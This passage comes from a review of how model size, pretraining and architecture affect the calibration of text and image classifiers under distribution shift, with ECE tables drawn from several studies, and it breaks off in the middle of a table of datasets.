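| 4 / 512 | 87.24 | 57.61 | 3.63 | 14.55 | 11.16 | 9.01 |
| 8 / 512 | 88.72 | 63.13 | 4.46 | 15.43 | 9.38 | 8.84 |
| 12 / 768 (BERT-base) | 89.29 | 69.88 | 2.70 | 7.25 | 4.06 | 7.59 |

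On MNLI, ECE fell from 19.64 points in the smallest model to 7.25 in the largest. This trend remained and became smoother after temperature scaling with SNLI data. ECE did not improve with size on in-distribution data. On SNLI it was 2.61 in the smallest model and 2.70 in the largest, and on SST-2 it rose with size from 4.49 to 8.07. On TwitterPPDB, ECE fell only from 8.89 to 7.59, and most of the models in between were no better than the smallest.

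The figures after temperature scaling make it possible to tell which route the improvement on MNLI took. Each scaled model's mean confidence on SNLI must lie within its remaining ECE of its accuracy, which was 0.8 to 1.4 points. If the models were overconfident throughout on MNLI, their mean confidence there is simply accuracy plus ECE. The fall in confidence then lies within these ranges:

| Layers / width | Fall in accuracy, SNLI to MNLI | Fall in confidence |
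|---|---|---|
| 2 / 128 | 34.3 | 14.8 to 17.1 |
| 4 / 256 | 30.1 | 16.0 to 18.4 |
| 4 / 512 | 29.6 | 17.7 to 19.3 |
| 8 / 512 | 25.6 | 14.8 to 17.6 |
| 12 / 768 | 19.4 | 14.1 to 16.7 |

Confidence fell by roughly the same amount at every size, but accuracy fell by 15 points less in the largest model than in the smallest, which accounts for essentially all of the improvement in calibration. BERT-base was better calibrated on MNLI because it got more of the questions right, and its confidence was no more sensitive to the shift than that of a model with 4 million parameters. This also explains the TwitterPPDB result, where accuracy differed little between the smallest model (86.0%) and the largest (87.4%).

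Small chat models that state their confidence in words show a similar pattern. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that their median stated confidence stays between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and that ECE falls with size because accuracy rises towards the stated confidence.

Desai and Durrett's experiment has no pretrained model as small as ESIM, but Dan and Roth's smallest model allows a rough comparison. It is a pretrained transformer with 4 million parameters, the same number as ESIM. Both papers trained on SNLI, tested on MNLI and used ten bins, and their results for BERT-base are close (7.25 and 7.03). The small pretrained transformer had an ECE of 19.64 points on MNLI, much worse than ESIM's 12.78, and its accuracy was 13 points lower. On TwitterPPDB the two were about equal. The match is far from exact, because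 ESIM's design is specialised for sentence pairs and its parameter count may leave out its word vectors. But the comparison suggests that pretraining a transformer is not enough to protect calibration if the model is very small.

Parameter count may not be the aspect of size that matters for calibration. Dan and Roth also tested ALBERT, which has the same number of layers and the same width as BERT-base but reuses its weights across layers, so it has only 12 million parameters. On MNLI, its accuracy was 67.1% and its ECE was 8.36, close to BERT-base's 7.25. After temperature scaling, the gap widened, with ALBERT at 8.13 and BERT-base at 4.06. The comparison is loose because the two models were pretrained differently, but again the model that kept more of its accuracy on MNLI had the lower ECE.

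Xiao and colleagues extended the comparison to larger models. They fine-tuned the base (109 to 140 million parameters) and large (335 to 350 million) versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, XLNet and DeBERTa. They tested each with six random seeds on three shifts: from film reviews to restaurant reviews, from MNLI to SNLI, and from SWAG to HellaSWAG. The large versions had lower ECE on the shifted data. On familiar data their ECE was slightly higher, except on SWAG, where it was clearly lower.

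These results make it unlikely that Dan and Roth's finding is peculiar to BERT, but it is less clear that higher accuracy explains the better calibration, as it did in their case. Xiao and colleagues report that the large versions also made fewer errors under shift, and that calibration error and error rate went together across models. But they don't give mean confidence, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues found that going from BERT-base to BERT-large did not reduce the loss of accuracy under shift. From SST-2 to IMDb, for example, the base version lost 4.4 points and the large version 5.3, although the large version was still slightly more accurate on IMDb. In that range of sizes, then, a larger model may do little more to improve calibration through accuracy.

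### Evidence that pretraining and size raise confidence

Chen and colleagues drew a much less favourable conclusion. They studied how calibration changes as a model fits its training data more closely, and varied six factors: dataset difficulty, the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the number of trainable parameters, model size and whether the model was pretrained. They tested T5 and RoBERTa on film review sentiment (SST-2), inference (MNLI), news topics (AG News) and the topics of Yahoo questions.

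All six factors produced a similar sequence. Accuracy and confidence first rise at different speeds, in what Chen and colleagues call the under-fitted state. ECE falls if accuracy rises faster and grows if confidence rises faster. In the later, over-fitted state, accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, and ECE steadily increases. Confidence in wrong answers rises in both states. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn to be calibrated during training, and that a low ECE on familiar data comes from high accuracy combined with a tendency toward high confidence.

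The effect of model size followed this pattern. The comparison covered four sizes of T5, up to 3 billion parameters, and six sizes of RoBERTa. For T5 on SST-2 and MNLI, larger models were considerably more accurate and had lower ECE. On Yahoo, accuracy leveled off while confidence kept rising with size, so ECE increased in both families. A larger model can therefore be better or worse calibrated, depending on whether the added size still improves accuracy on the task.

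Chen and colleagues ran the most direct pretraining experiment in text, comparing pretrained T5 and RoBERTa with the same networks trained from random weights. This kept size and architecture the same, which Desai and Durrett's comparison did not. Pretraining lowered ECE on the two easier datasets, SST-2 and AG News, but made a negligible difference on MNLI and Yahoo, a considerably weaker benefit than is usually claimed. However, the experiment used only in-distribution data, so it doesn't show whether the pretrained networks would have stayed better calibrated on a new dataset.

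Size and pretraining also consistently raised the average confidence of wrong answers. This is harmful when people act on confident predictions, but it can happen even as calibration improves. Suppose a small model is right 70% of the time, with a mean confidence of 75% when right and 70% when wrong. Its overall confidence is 73.5%, a signed gap of +3.5 points. A large model is right 90% of the time, with a mean confidence of 94% when right and 80% when wrong. Its overall confidence is 92.6%, a gap of +2.6 points. The large model is 10 points more confident when wrong, but it is slightly better calibrated overall because it makes a third as many mistakes.

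The two averages also cover different questions. A larger model gets the easier questions right, so its remaining mistakes have other causes, such as a misleading cue or a wrong label. It would be fairer to compare the two models' confidence on the questions both get wrong, but Chen and colleagues don't report this.

### Whether the studies conflict

The studies disagree mostly because they used different data. Chen and colleagues varied size and pretraining only on in-distribution data, where the other studies largely agree with them. Dan and Roth found that smaller models were as well calibrated as BERT-base on in-distribution data, and often better. Xiao and colleagues found the large versions slightly worse on two of three tasks. All the clear evidence that size helps comes from shifted data, on which Chen and colleagues tested T5 and RoBERTa at only one size each.

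Chen and colleagues' two states also help explain when greater size improves calibration. A larger model mainly gains confidence on familiar data, because accuracy there is often close to its ceiling. Accuracy is usually lower on shifted data, so a larger model can still improve it a lot. Going from the smallest to the largest of Dan and Roth's models added 7 points of accuracy on SNLI, where ECE did not improve, and 22 points on MNLI, where ECE fell sharply. On TwitterPPDB, size added only 1.4 points of accuracy, and ECE barely changed.

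The exception that Xiao and colleagues found also fits. They suggest that large models were better calibrated on SWAG because larger models are more aware of their uncertainty when reasoning. A simpler explanation is that accuracy on SWAG was not yet close to its ceiling. In Desai and Durrett's experiment, BERT-base's accuracy was 79% on SWAG, compared with 90% on SNLI and QQP.

This account is incomplete, because on SST-2 Dan and Roth's models became worse calibrated with size, even though accuracy rose from 80% to 91%, while T5 became better calibrated. The effect of size on calibration must therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the task. Dan and Roth trained for two to four epochs (passes through the data) and chose the number by accuracy, and Xiao and colleagues stopped training when validation results no longer improved. Chen and colleagues deliberately trained for longer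 to test the effect. A large model fine-tuned for too long could lose some of the advantage that these comparisons found.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as good calibration. Chen and colleagues focus mostly on confidence in wrong answers, and by that measure larger and pretrained models are worse. Desai and Durrett, Dan and Roth, and Xiao and colleagues focus on ECE, and by that measure larger and pretrained models are better under most shifts. Someone who has a person check every answer below 80% confidence needs to know what share of all answers are wrong but have at least 80% confidence. None of these papers reports that share, which depends on both the error rate and the confidence in errors.

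The largest gap in the evidence is that neither comparison isolates the effect of pretraining under distribution shift. The comparison with random weights kept architecture and size the same but included no shifted data. Desai and Durrett tested on shifted data but changed architecture and size along with pretraining. An experiment could isolate the effect by fine-tuning the same transformer on SNLI from pretrained and from random weights, then testing both versions on MNLI. It would also need to report mean confidence to show how any benefit arose.

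### A 2026 test with newer language models

The models in these studies are small by current standards, and a test on newer ones gives a different answer about size. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, fine-tuned two language models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to choose among numbered options. The training data came from four tasks, including news topics and film-review sentiment. They then tested the models in nine shifted settings, such as bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents (Banking77), financial tweets with 20 topics, and exam questions from the benchmark MMLU. Here are their averages over three training runs, with ECE converted to percentage points:

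| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in-distribution | 78.5 | 91.4 |
| Accuracy, shifted | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| ECE, shifted, before fine-tuning | 28.9 | 18.2 |
| ECE, shifted, after fine-tuning | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| ECE, shifted, with temperature scaling | 8.7 | 7.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the larger model was much better calibrated on the shifted data. After fine-tuning, the two models were equally well calibrated, although the larger one's accuracy was 16 points higher. Temperature scaling gave the larger model a calibration advantage of less than a point. After temperature scaling, the larger model was worse calibrated on two of the three new subject areas, with an ECE of 12.8 points on Banking77 and 16.7 on the financial tweets, compared with 10.8 and 11.4 for the smaller model. It was better calibrated on MMLU, at 7.7 against 9.5.

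On Banking77, the smaller model matched the larger one on ECE, although the larger model was far more accurate and therefore far more useful. The smaller model was right on 19.2% of the requests, with a mean confidence of at most 30%. The larger model was right on 56.3%, with a mean confidence of at most 69%. In Dan and Roth's experiment, confidence fell by about the same amount at every size, so the models that kept more accuracy were better calibrated. On Banking77, the smaller model's confidence fell much further than the larger model's, which cancelled the larger model's advantage in accuracy.

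The comparison is less controlled than Dan and Roth's. The smaller model had 500 training examples per task and the larger one 250, and both had already been post-trained, possibly in different ways. The larger model's ECE after fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs, so three runs may not be enough to detect a modest benefit from size. The runs do show that a large gain in accuracy on shifted data can occur without a comparable gain in calibration.

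## Architecture and model size in image classifiers

In the text classifiers that Dan and Roth tested, larger models were better calibrated under shift mainly because they kept more of their accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found a similar benefit from size in image classifiers on heavily corrupted images. They also found differences in calibration between kinds of network that neither size nor the amount of pretraining seemed to explain, and suggested that architecture, the design of the network, was responsible. Later studies give mixed evidence that size helps, and suggest that training matters at least as much as architecture.

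### How the designs differ

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a simple pattern, such as an edge, in a few neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, so the network can relate opposite corners of the image only after many layers. This design has a spatial inductive bias, meaning that it is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

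A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and processes them much as a language model processes words. From the first layer, its attention mechanism can combine information from all the patches, and the image determines how much each patch counts. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into patches but has no attention. It alternates between combining information across patches and combining the features within each patch, using the same weights for every image. Both designs have fewer built-in assumptions about spatial structure than a ResNet, so they have to learn more from data.

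Newer designs combine features of convolutional networks and transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduces ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses design choices and training methods from transformers. Swin is a transformer that limits attention to small windows, which shift from layer to layer.

### The 2021 comparison

Minderer and colleagues released measurements of 180 models from 16 families, each on 79 datasets. Their paper focuses on 28 of these models, from eight families. Besides ViT and MLP-Mixer, the families include BiT (ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections), SimCLR (ResNets pretrained without labels), ResNeXt-WSL (convolutional networks trained on billions of social-media hashtags) and CLIP, which learns to match images with text. All the models except CLIP were trained at least partly on ImageNet.

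The 79 datasets are the clean ImageNet validation images, the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, and three sets of natural images. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The team fitted a temperature for each model on 10,000 clean images and kept it for the shifted data, so the scaling could not correct for the shift.

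Before temperature scaling, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated on clean images compared with older networks, and their results overlapped. After scaling removed each model's general over- or underconfidence, ViT and MLP-Mixer had the lowest ECE for their accuracy, followed by BiT and then SimCLR. ECE also rose more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families as corruption became more severe, both before and after scaling.

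### Size on clean and shifted images

Within most model families, larger models had slightly higher ECE on clean images. In one pair of ViTs, the larger model had a lower error rate than the smaller one (11.8% vs. 19.4%) but a higher ECE (1.7 vs. 1.0 points). Sampling error probably didn't create this trend, because it inflates ECE most in less accurate models. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger models were more accurate and better calibrated.

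On heavily corrupted images, the trend reversed in most families, especially after temperature scaling. Error rate and ECE both rose more slowly in larger models as corruption increased. Minderer and colleagues don't report mean confidence, so it isn't certain that the smaller loss of accuracy explains the better calibration, but the pattern matches the one in Dan and Roth's text models.

The benefit of size does not extend to every shift. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, measured the ECE of 13 models that had the same pretraining dataset, ImageNet-21k, and further training on ImageNet. They did not use temperature scaling. Their test sets included ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Here are the smallest and largest members of each family:

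| Family | Parameters (millions) | ECE, clean | ECE, ImageNetV2 | ECE, ImageNet-A | ECE, ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 25 → 936 | 3.5 → 9.4 | 8.5 → 15.8 | 42.9 → 29.9 | 24.9 → 31.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 88 → 348 | 2.9 → 2.4 | 2.9 → 4.0 | 8.3 → 7.5 | 8.9 → 11.2 |
| ViT | 86 → 304 | 1.4 → 1.8 | 4.7 → 5.3 | 22.9 → 12.0 | 13.0 → 10.7 |
| Swin | 87 → 195 | 8.4 → 5.5 | 4.9 → 3.0 | 8.8 → 6.2 | 7.8 → 8.7 |

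The largest model was better calibrated than the smallest in all four families on ImageNet-A, but only in ViT on the sketches. Accuracy explains much of this difference. On the sketches, the larger ViT was 28 points more accurate than the smaller one, while the other families gained between 4 and 8 points. On ImageNet-A, ECE improved most in BiT and ViT, where accuracy rose by 20 and 23 points. Larger models therefore seem to be better calibrated under shift when they are much more accurate on the new data, and they may be worse calibrated when the accuracy gain is small.

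The effect of size on clean images also varies between families. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public repositories. Across all of them, ECE had almost no correlation with the number of parameters. Within single families the correlation was often strong, but its direction differed. The figures below are rank correlations between size and calibration, where +1 means that every larger model is better calibrated than every smaller one, and −1 means the opposite:

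| Family | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BiT | 8 | −0.85 |
| ViT, trained by the most successful methods | 31 | −0.67 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.03 |
| ViT, trained by other methods | 26 | 0.41 |
| XCiT (another transformer) | 28 | 0.94 |
| XCiT, with distillation | 28 | 0.02 |

The BiT and first ViT figures agree with Minderer and colleagues' result on clean images. The two XCiT rows are more surprising, because they show that the effect of size can depend on the training method even when the design stays the same. The second group of XCiT models was trained partly to imitate another model's outputs, a method called distillation, and this removed the relation between size and calibration.

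*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports an accuracy of 83.7% and an ECE of 0.01 on ImageNet-C for a ViT with 22 billion parameters, compared with 70.1% and 0.05 for a ViT-L/32 with about 300 million. On clean images, the larger model also achieved a better combination of accuracy and ECE than any of the models in Minderer and colleagues' plot. However, it also differs from the smaller model in using smaller patches and a slightly altered design. A version of ViT-L/32 with a low-compute form of ensembling and an extra component for uncertain labels achieved most of the same improvement in ECE, reaching 0.02, although its accuracy was only 71.3%.

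Minderer and colleagues also asked whether the small loss of calibration on clean images is a reason to avoid larger models. They considered a user who either accepts a prediction or pays a fixed cost to refer the image, for instance to a physician. The largest BiT model had an error rate 8 points lower than the smallest and an ECE 0.9 points higher, and it cost less to use at any referral rate up to 70%. This is a lenient test of calibration, because at a fixed referral rate the choice of images to refer depends only on how the model ranks them by confidence. Making a calibrated model 10 points overconfident on every image would not change which images are referred. The result therefore shows the benefit of accuracy, but it is little evidence about applications that use the probability itself.

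### The argument for architecture

Minderer and colleagues attributed the difference in calibration between ViT and BiT models to architecture after ruling out two other explanations, the first of which was model size. On a graph of ECE against error rate, the models in each family form a curve. On clean images, making a BiT model larger generally moves it along the BiT curve, towards lower error and slightly higher ECE. The ViT curve lies below the BiT curve, so a ViT is better calibrated than a BiT model of the same accuracy. Changing a BiT model's size doesn't move it onto the ViT curve, so size can't fully explain the difference between the families.

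The study also compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. It describes this as a 300-fold increase, though the ratio is about 230. After temperature scaling, the smallest model, BiT-R50x1, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, in order of dataset size. The larger BiT-R101x3 had ECEs of 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, with no steady trend. More data made the models more accurate, but BiT's calibration stayed between that of SimCLR and ViT.

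Models pretrained on more images had usually also trained for longer, so further experiments varied one of these factors at a time. The number of images again had no consistent effect on ECE. Longer pretraining lowered the error rate of BiT-R101x3 from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 1.9 to 2.8 points. Much like a change in size, longer pretraining moved the model along its family's curve.

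Size and pretraining apparently did not explain the differences in calibration between model families, which left architecture as a possible explanation. The two families without convolutions were the best calibrated. Minderer and colleagues call architecture "a major determinant" of calibration in their abstract, but in the main text they only "speculate" that architecture, and in particular its spatial inductive bias, plays an important role.

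### Weaknesses in the argument

An argument by elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and this one leaves out most of the training procedure. The model families also differ in their training labels, training objectives, data augmentation and regularization, any of which could affect calibration.

The paper's own results suggest that at least one of them does. BiT and SimCLR are both families of ResNets, yet SimCLR models were worse calibrated than BiT models of the same accuracy. The main difference between them is that BiT was pretrained on labelled images and SimCLR was pretrained without labels. A difference between two families' curves therefore isn't enough to show that architecture is the cause.

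The pretraining tests are also too narrow to support the conclusion. They involve only BiT models, so they don't show that a ViT would keep its advantage with less pretraining. More importantly, the tests in both the main text and the appendix measured ECE only on clean ImageNet images. Minderer and colleagues never tested whether the amount of pretraining changes calibration on shifted images, where pretraining is supposed to help.

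Pinto and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They measured ECE for ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, which have almost the same number of parameters, with ImageNet-21k pretraining and without it:

| Test data | ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | Swin-B, pretrained | ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | Swin-B, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 2.9 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
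| ImageNet-R | 2.6 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 8.3 | 8.6 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.9 | 7.5 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

On clean images, pretraining changed the ECE of ConvNeXt-B by only half a point, which fits the finding for BiT. On ImageNet-A and the sketches, it lowered the ECE of both models by 12 to 15 points. With the same pretraining, the convolutional network and the transformer differed in ECE by at most about 2 points on each shifted dataset. For this pair of models, pretraining mattered far more than architecture under substantial shift, which a test on clean images alone would not have shown.

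Part of the benefit probably came from higher accuracy. Pretraining raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B by 17 points on ImageNet-A and by 10 on the sketches. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports a larger gain on ImageNet-A, from 36.7% to 62.3%, though its pretrained model also used larger images. Pinto and colleagues' comparison is less controlled than an experiment because they used published models whose training may have differed in other ways.

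### Convolutional networks with modern training

The convolutional networks in the 2021 comparison were mostly ResNets and their relatives, which are older than ViT. Pinto and colleagues argue that this made the comparison unfair, and they found no overall winner once they included ConvNeXt. Among their pretrained models, a ViT had the lowest ECE on clean images, a ConvNeXt on ImageNetV2, and a Swin on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the sketches. The BiT models are convolutional like ConvNeXt but were much worse calibrated under shift, with an ECE of 24 points or more on the sketches, compared with 9 to 11 for ConvNeXt.

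Some of BiT's poor results came from how the test images were preprocessed. Pinto and colleagues first resized and cropped the images in a standard way for every model, then repeated the test with the settings recommended for each one. The recommended settings reduced the ECE of BiT-R50x1 from 3.5 points to 1.6 on clean images and from 42.9 to 19.7 on ImageNet-A, without retraining. The ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin results barely changed.

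Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared a more closely matched pair, a ConvNeXt and a ViT of nearly equal size. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and had 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was better calibrated on clean images, and the two were about equally well calibrated on ImageNet-R. ConvNeXt also had the lower ECE in most of their comparisons at other sizes. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if spatial assumptions like ConvNeXt's harmed calibration, as Minderer and colleagues suspected.

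Vishniakov and colleagues then compared these models with versions of the same two designs trained by the CLIP method. The CLIP versions were more accurate on ImageNet-R but had higher ECE because they were overconfident. The team concluded that training data and objectives may influence calibration more than architecture does. However, the CLIP models had never trained on ImageNet's labels, while the others had, so pretraining was not the only difference between them. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues think their result differs because they used CLIP models from a different developer. Galil and colleagues also found good calibration in a CLIP model with an added classification layer. Its ECE was 1.3 points, lower than that of 96% of the models they tested.

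### One design, different results

In Galil and colleagues' survey of 523 models, the calibration of ViTs varied with their training procedure. Before temperature scaling, one group of ViTs had the best calibration of all the models on clean ImageNet images, and one of the smallest, ViT-T/16, had an ECE of only 0.5 points. After scaling, these ViTs were still among the best, but the fastest versions of another design, HardCoRe-NAS, had the lowest ECE. Other ViTs with a similar architecture were unremarkable. Only three of the seven training procedures that Galil and colleagues compared produced the outstanding ViTs.

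Galil and colleagues could not identify a shared feature that explained why the three procedures succeeded. Pretraining did not explain it, because one successful procedure did not use it and one unsuccessful procedure did. In eight pairs of ViTs that differed only in pretraining, it lowered ECE only slightly. Elaborate data augmentation was also an unlikely cause, because two of the successful procedures did not use it. All three used a batch size of 4,096, while the others used 2,048 or less, but they doubted that this could account for such a large difference. Across the whole survey, distillation improved ECE more than any other training method, even when the teacher model was poorly calibrated.

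This also casts doubt on the matched comparison with ConvNeXt. Vishniakov and colleagues' ViT was trained with DeiT3, one of the four procedures that Galil and colleagues found unsuccessful. ConvNeXt might not have been better calibrated than a ViT from one of the other three. Neither study can show which architecture is better in general, because each architecture's result depends on how its developers trained it.

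ConvNeXt's measured calibration varies just as much between studies. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an ECE of 9.4 points for a pretrained ConvNeXt-B on clean ImageNet images. Pinto and colleagues measured 2.9 for a model with the same name, from the same software library and with similar pretraining. This 6.5-point difference is larger than most differences between architectures on clean images. Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt was underconfident, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 1.6 points. Scaling reduced their ViT's ECE from 3.8 to 2.1, so ConvNeXt was the better calibrated of the two only after scaling.

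Such reversals may be common. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) tested 11 vision transformers of different designs and found that a model's rank by ECE before temperature scaling poorly predicted its rank afterwards. Ranks on ImageNet also poorly predicted ranks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Eleven models are a small sample, but if architecture largely determined calibration, the ranking should be more stable across datasets.

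### Biomedical images

Hekler and colleagues also compared architectures on medical images, and there the convolutional networks did better throughout. They took two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT and BEiT), all pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on four datasets:

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
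| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four retinal conditions |

ResNet and ConvNeXt were both more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are good at detecting edges and textures, which suits medical images taken in a standard way, but they did not test this explanation. The networks' higher accuracy could account for some of their better calibration. The ultrasound result is also uncertain because the test set is only part of the 780 images, and chance differences can noticeably inflate ECE in such a small set.

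In these four comparisons, the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so there was no distribution shift. The team tested shift only on the skin lesions, using 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. Some were general, such as noise and blur, and others imitated problems in clinical photographs, such as black corners or stray lettering. ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE of the four models on the corrupted images, well below ResNet's. But BEiT, a transformer, had the smallest rise in ECE and the smallest loss of accuracy, so ConvNeXt's advantage under shift was partly one it already had on clean images. None of the tests used images from a new hospital or a different scanner, so they can't show whether convolutional networks would stay better calibrated after such a change.

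The skin-lesion results also give reason to doubt that calibration under shift is a property of the architecture. On ImageNet-C, the ECE of ConvNeXt and BEiT fell as corruption became more severe, because both models started out underconfident. After fine-tuning on skin lesions, their ECE rose with the error rate, as it does in most older networks. Hekler and colleagues concluded that the robustness they saw on ImageNet came from the training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than the architecture.

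## Pretraining in image classifiers

Pretraining usually improves the calibration of image classifiers, and the benefit is larger and more consistent on shifted data than on in-distribution data. Some of the evidence compares pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, while the rest addresses the separate question of whether more pretraining helps.

### An early experiment on small images

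Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained from scratch could match the accuracy of pretrained ones if they trained for long enough. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika made an early case for pretraining in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), replying that it still improves other things, including calibration.

They used Wide ResNets, which are ResNets with unusually wide layers. One version trained from random weights for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet categories at low resolution. The other trained first on a shrunken copy of ImageNet and then on the target dataset for only 10 or 20 epochs. The mean error below is a version of ECE, and the root-mean-square (RMS) error gives more weight to large gaps. Both are in percentage points:

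| Dataset | Mean error, from scratch | Mean error, pretrained | RMS error, from scratch | RMS error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Pretraining cut both errors by more than half on every dataset. The true reduction may be larger, because each bin held only 100 predictions. Bins that small bias the error estimates upward, and this inflates low estimates proportionally more than high ones.

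The choice of pretraining images made little difference to calibration. A network pretrained on Places365, a collection of scenes, had an RMS calibration error of 3.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.9 for one pretrained on ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet experiment excluded the 200 target categories from the pretraining data, so the network had not already learned them.

All the experiment's calibration tests used in-distribution data, so they don't show what happens under shift. The pretrained networks were also trained on the labelled target images for far less time, and at a lower learning rate, than the networks trained from scratch. Guo and colleagues had linked overconfidence to prolonged training, so shorter fine-tuning may account for part of the improvement in calibration. Temperature scaling might also have achieved much of that improvement with less computation, as it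 did for Guo and colleagues' ResNet on CIFAR-100.

The paper's closest test to distribution shift used unrelated images, such as textures and random noise. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, an unrelated image received lower confidence than a familiar one 69.4% of the time without pretraining and 83.1% with it. The gains were smaller for CIFAR-10 (91.5% to 94.5%) and Tiny ImageNet (71.8% to 73.9%). Like the similar tests on text, this one measures only the ordering of confidences, not calibration.

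### One hundred pretrained models

Naganuma and colleagues studied distribution shift directly, using 100 pretrained models with 3 million to about 600 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on five datasets, each with several domains, and held out one domain of each for testing. On PACS, for instance, the models were trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object and tested on artworks. The other datasets were OfficeHome (65 everyday objects), DomainNet (345 categories in six styles), VLCS (photographs from four older collections) and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from five hospitals).

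ECE on the held-out domain fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of parameters. ECE also fell with more pretraining data. A second calibration measure, with equal numbers of predictions per bin, gave nearly the same values.

The result for pretraining data is narrow because it comes mainly from versions of ViT and ConvNeXt models pretrained on different ImageNet datasets. The smallest of these datasets has 1.4 million images and the others have 12 to 14 million, so the comparison is essentially between two amounts of data. The larger datasets also have at least 12 times as many categories, so finer labels could matter as much as extra images. Adding 300 million unlabelled images did not always lower ECE for EfficientNets, a family of small convolutional networks. ViTs pretrained with labels were better calibrated after fine-tuning than ViTs pretrained without them.

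MLP-Mixer and VGG, an older convolutional design, did not follow the trend with size. In both families, models with more parameters are not always more accurate. The VGG models have 133 to 144 million parameters but classify only 69% to 72% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, while a ResNet-50 with 26 million gets 76%. The larger of the two MLP-Mixers is less accurate than the smaller (72% against 77%). These exceptions suggest that accuracy, or something closely related to it, matters more than the number of parameters.

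Accuracy on the held-out domains points the same way. Naganuma and colleagues give average accuracies over three training runs for several models, all pretrained on the basic version of ImageNet. The first figure in each cell is for the training domains and the second for the held-out domain:

| Model (parameters) | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (26 million) | 96.5 → 82.8 | 89.0 → 60.5 | 52.1 → 57.0 | 85.3 → 73.9 |
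| ResNet-152 (60 million) | 96.5 → 89.2 | 90.0 → 65.4 | 55.4 → 59.8 | 84.6 → 73.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B (89 million) | 97.8 → 93.5 | 92.4 → 77.2 | 64.0 → 69.5 | 87.1 → 77.9 |

On PACS, the ResNet-50 lost 13.6 points of accuracy and the ConvNeXt-B lost only 4.3. Even if their confidence fell by the same amount, confidence minus accuracy would grow by about 9 points less in the ConvNeXt-B. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that larger models are less overconfident in new domains because they rely more on features that hold across domains. That may be true, but they don't report mean confidence, so smaller losses of accuracy could explain much of the trend.

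DomainNet is an odd test of distribution shift because all three models were more accurate on the held-out clip art than on the training domains. The training domains include infographics and very rough drawings, which are probably harder to recognise. A low ECE on the clip art is therefore weak evidence that a model stays calibrated when the data get harder.

The results could also have depended on which domain was held out, so the team repeated the test with other held-out domains on PACS and OfficeHome. They found similar trends, except where the task was easy. On OfficeHome's product photographs, for example, the largest ConvNeXt did worse than smaller ones. On Camelyon17, every model was over 90% accurate with an ECE near zero, which left little room for larger models to do better.

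The study includes no models trained from scratch, so it can't show how much pretraining contributes compared with none. It does support choosing a larger model with more pretraining over a smaller one with less.

### Training from scratch on real-world shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues made that comparison on eight tasks, most of them with shifts that could arise in practice:

| Dataset | Classes | Change between training and test data |
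|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | New subtypes of familiar animals |
| Entity30 | 30 | New subtypes of familiar categories |
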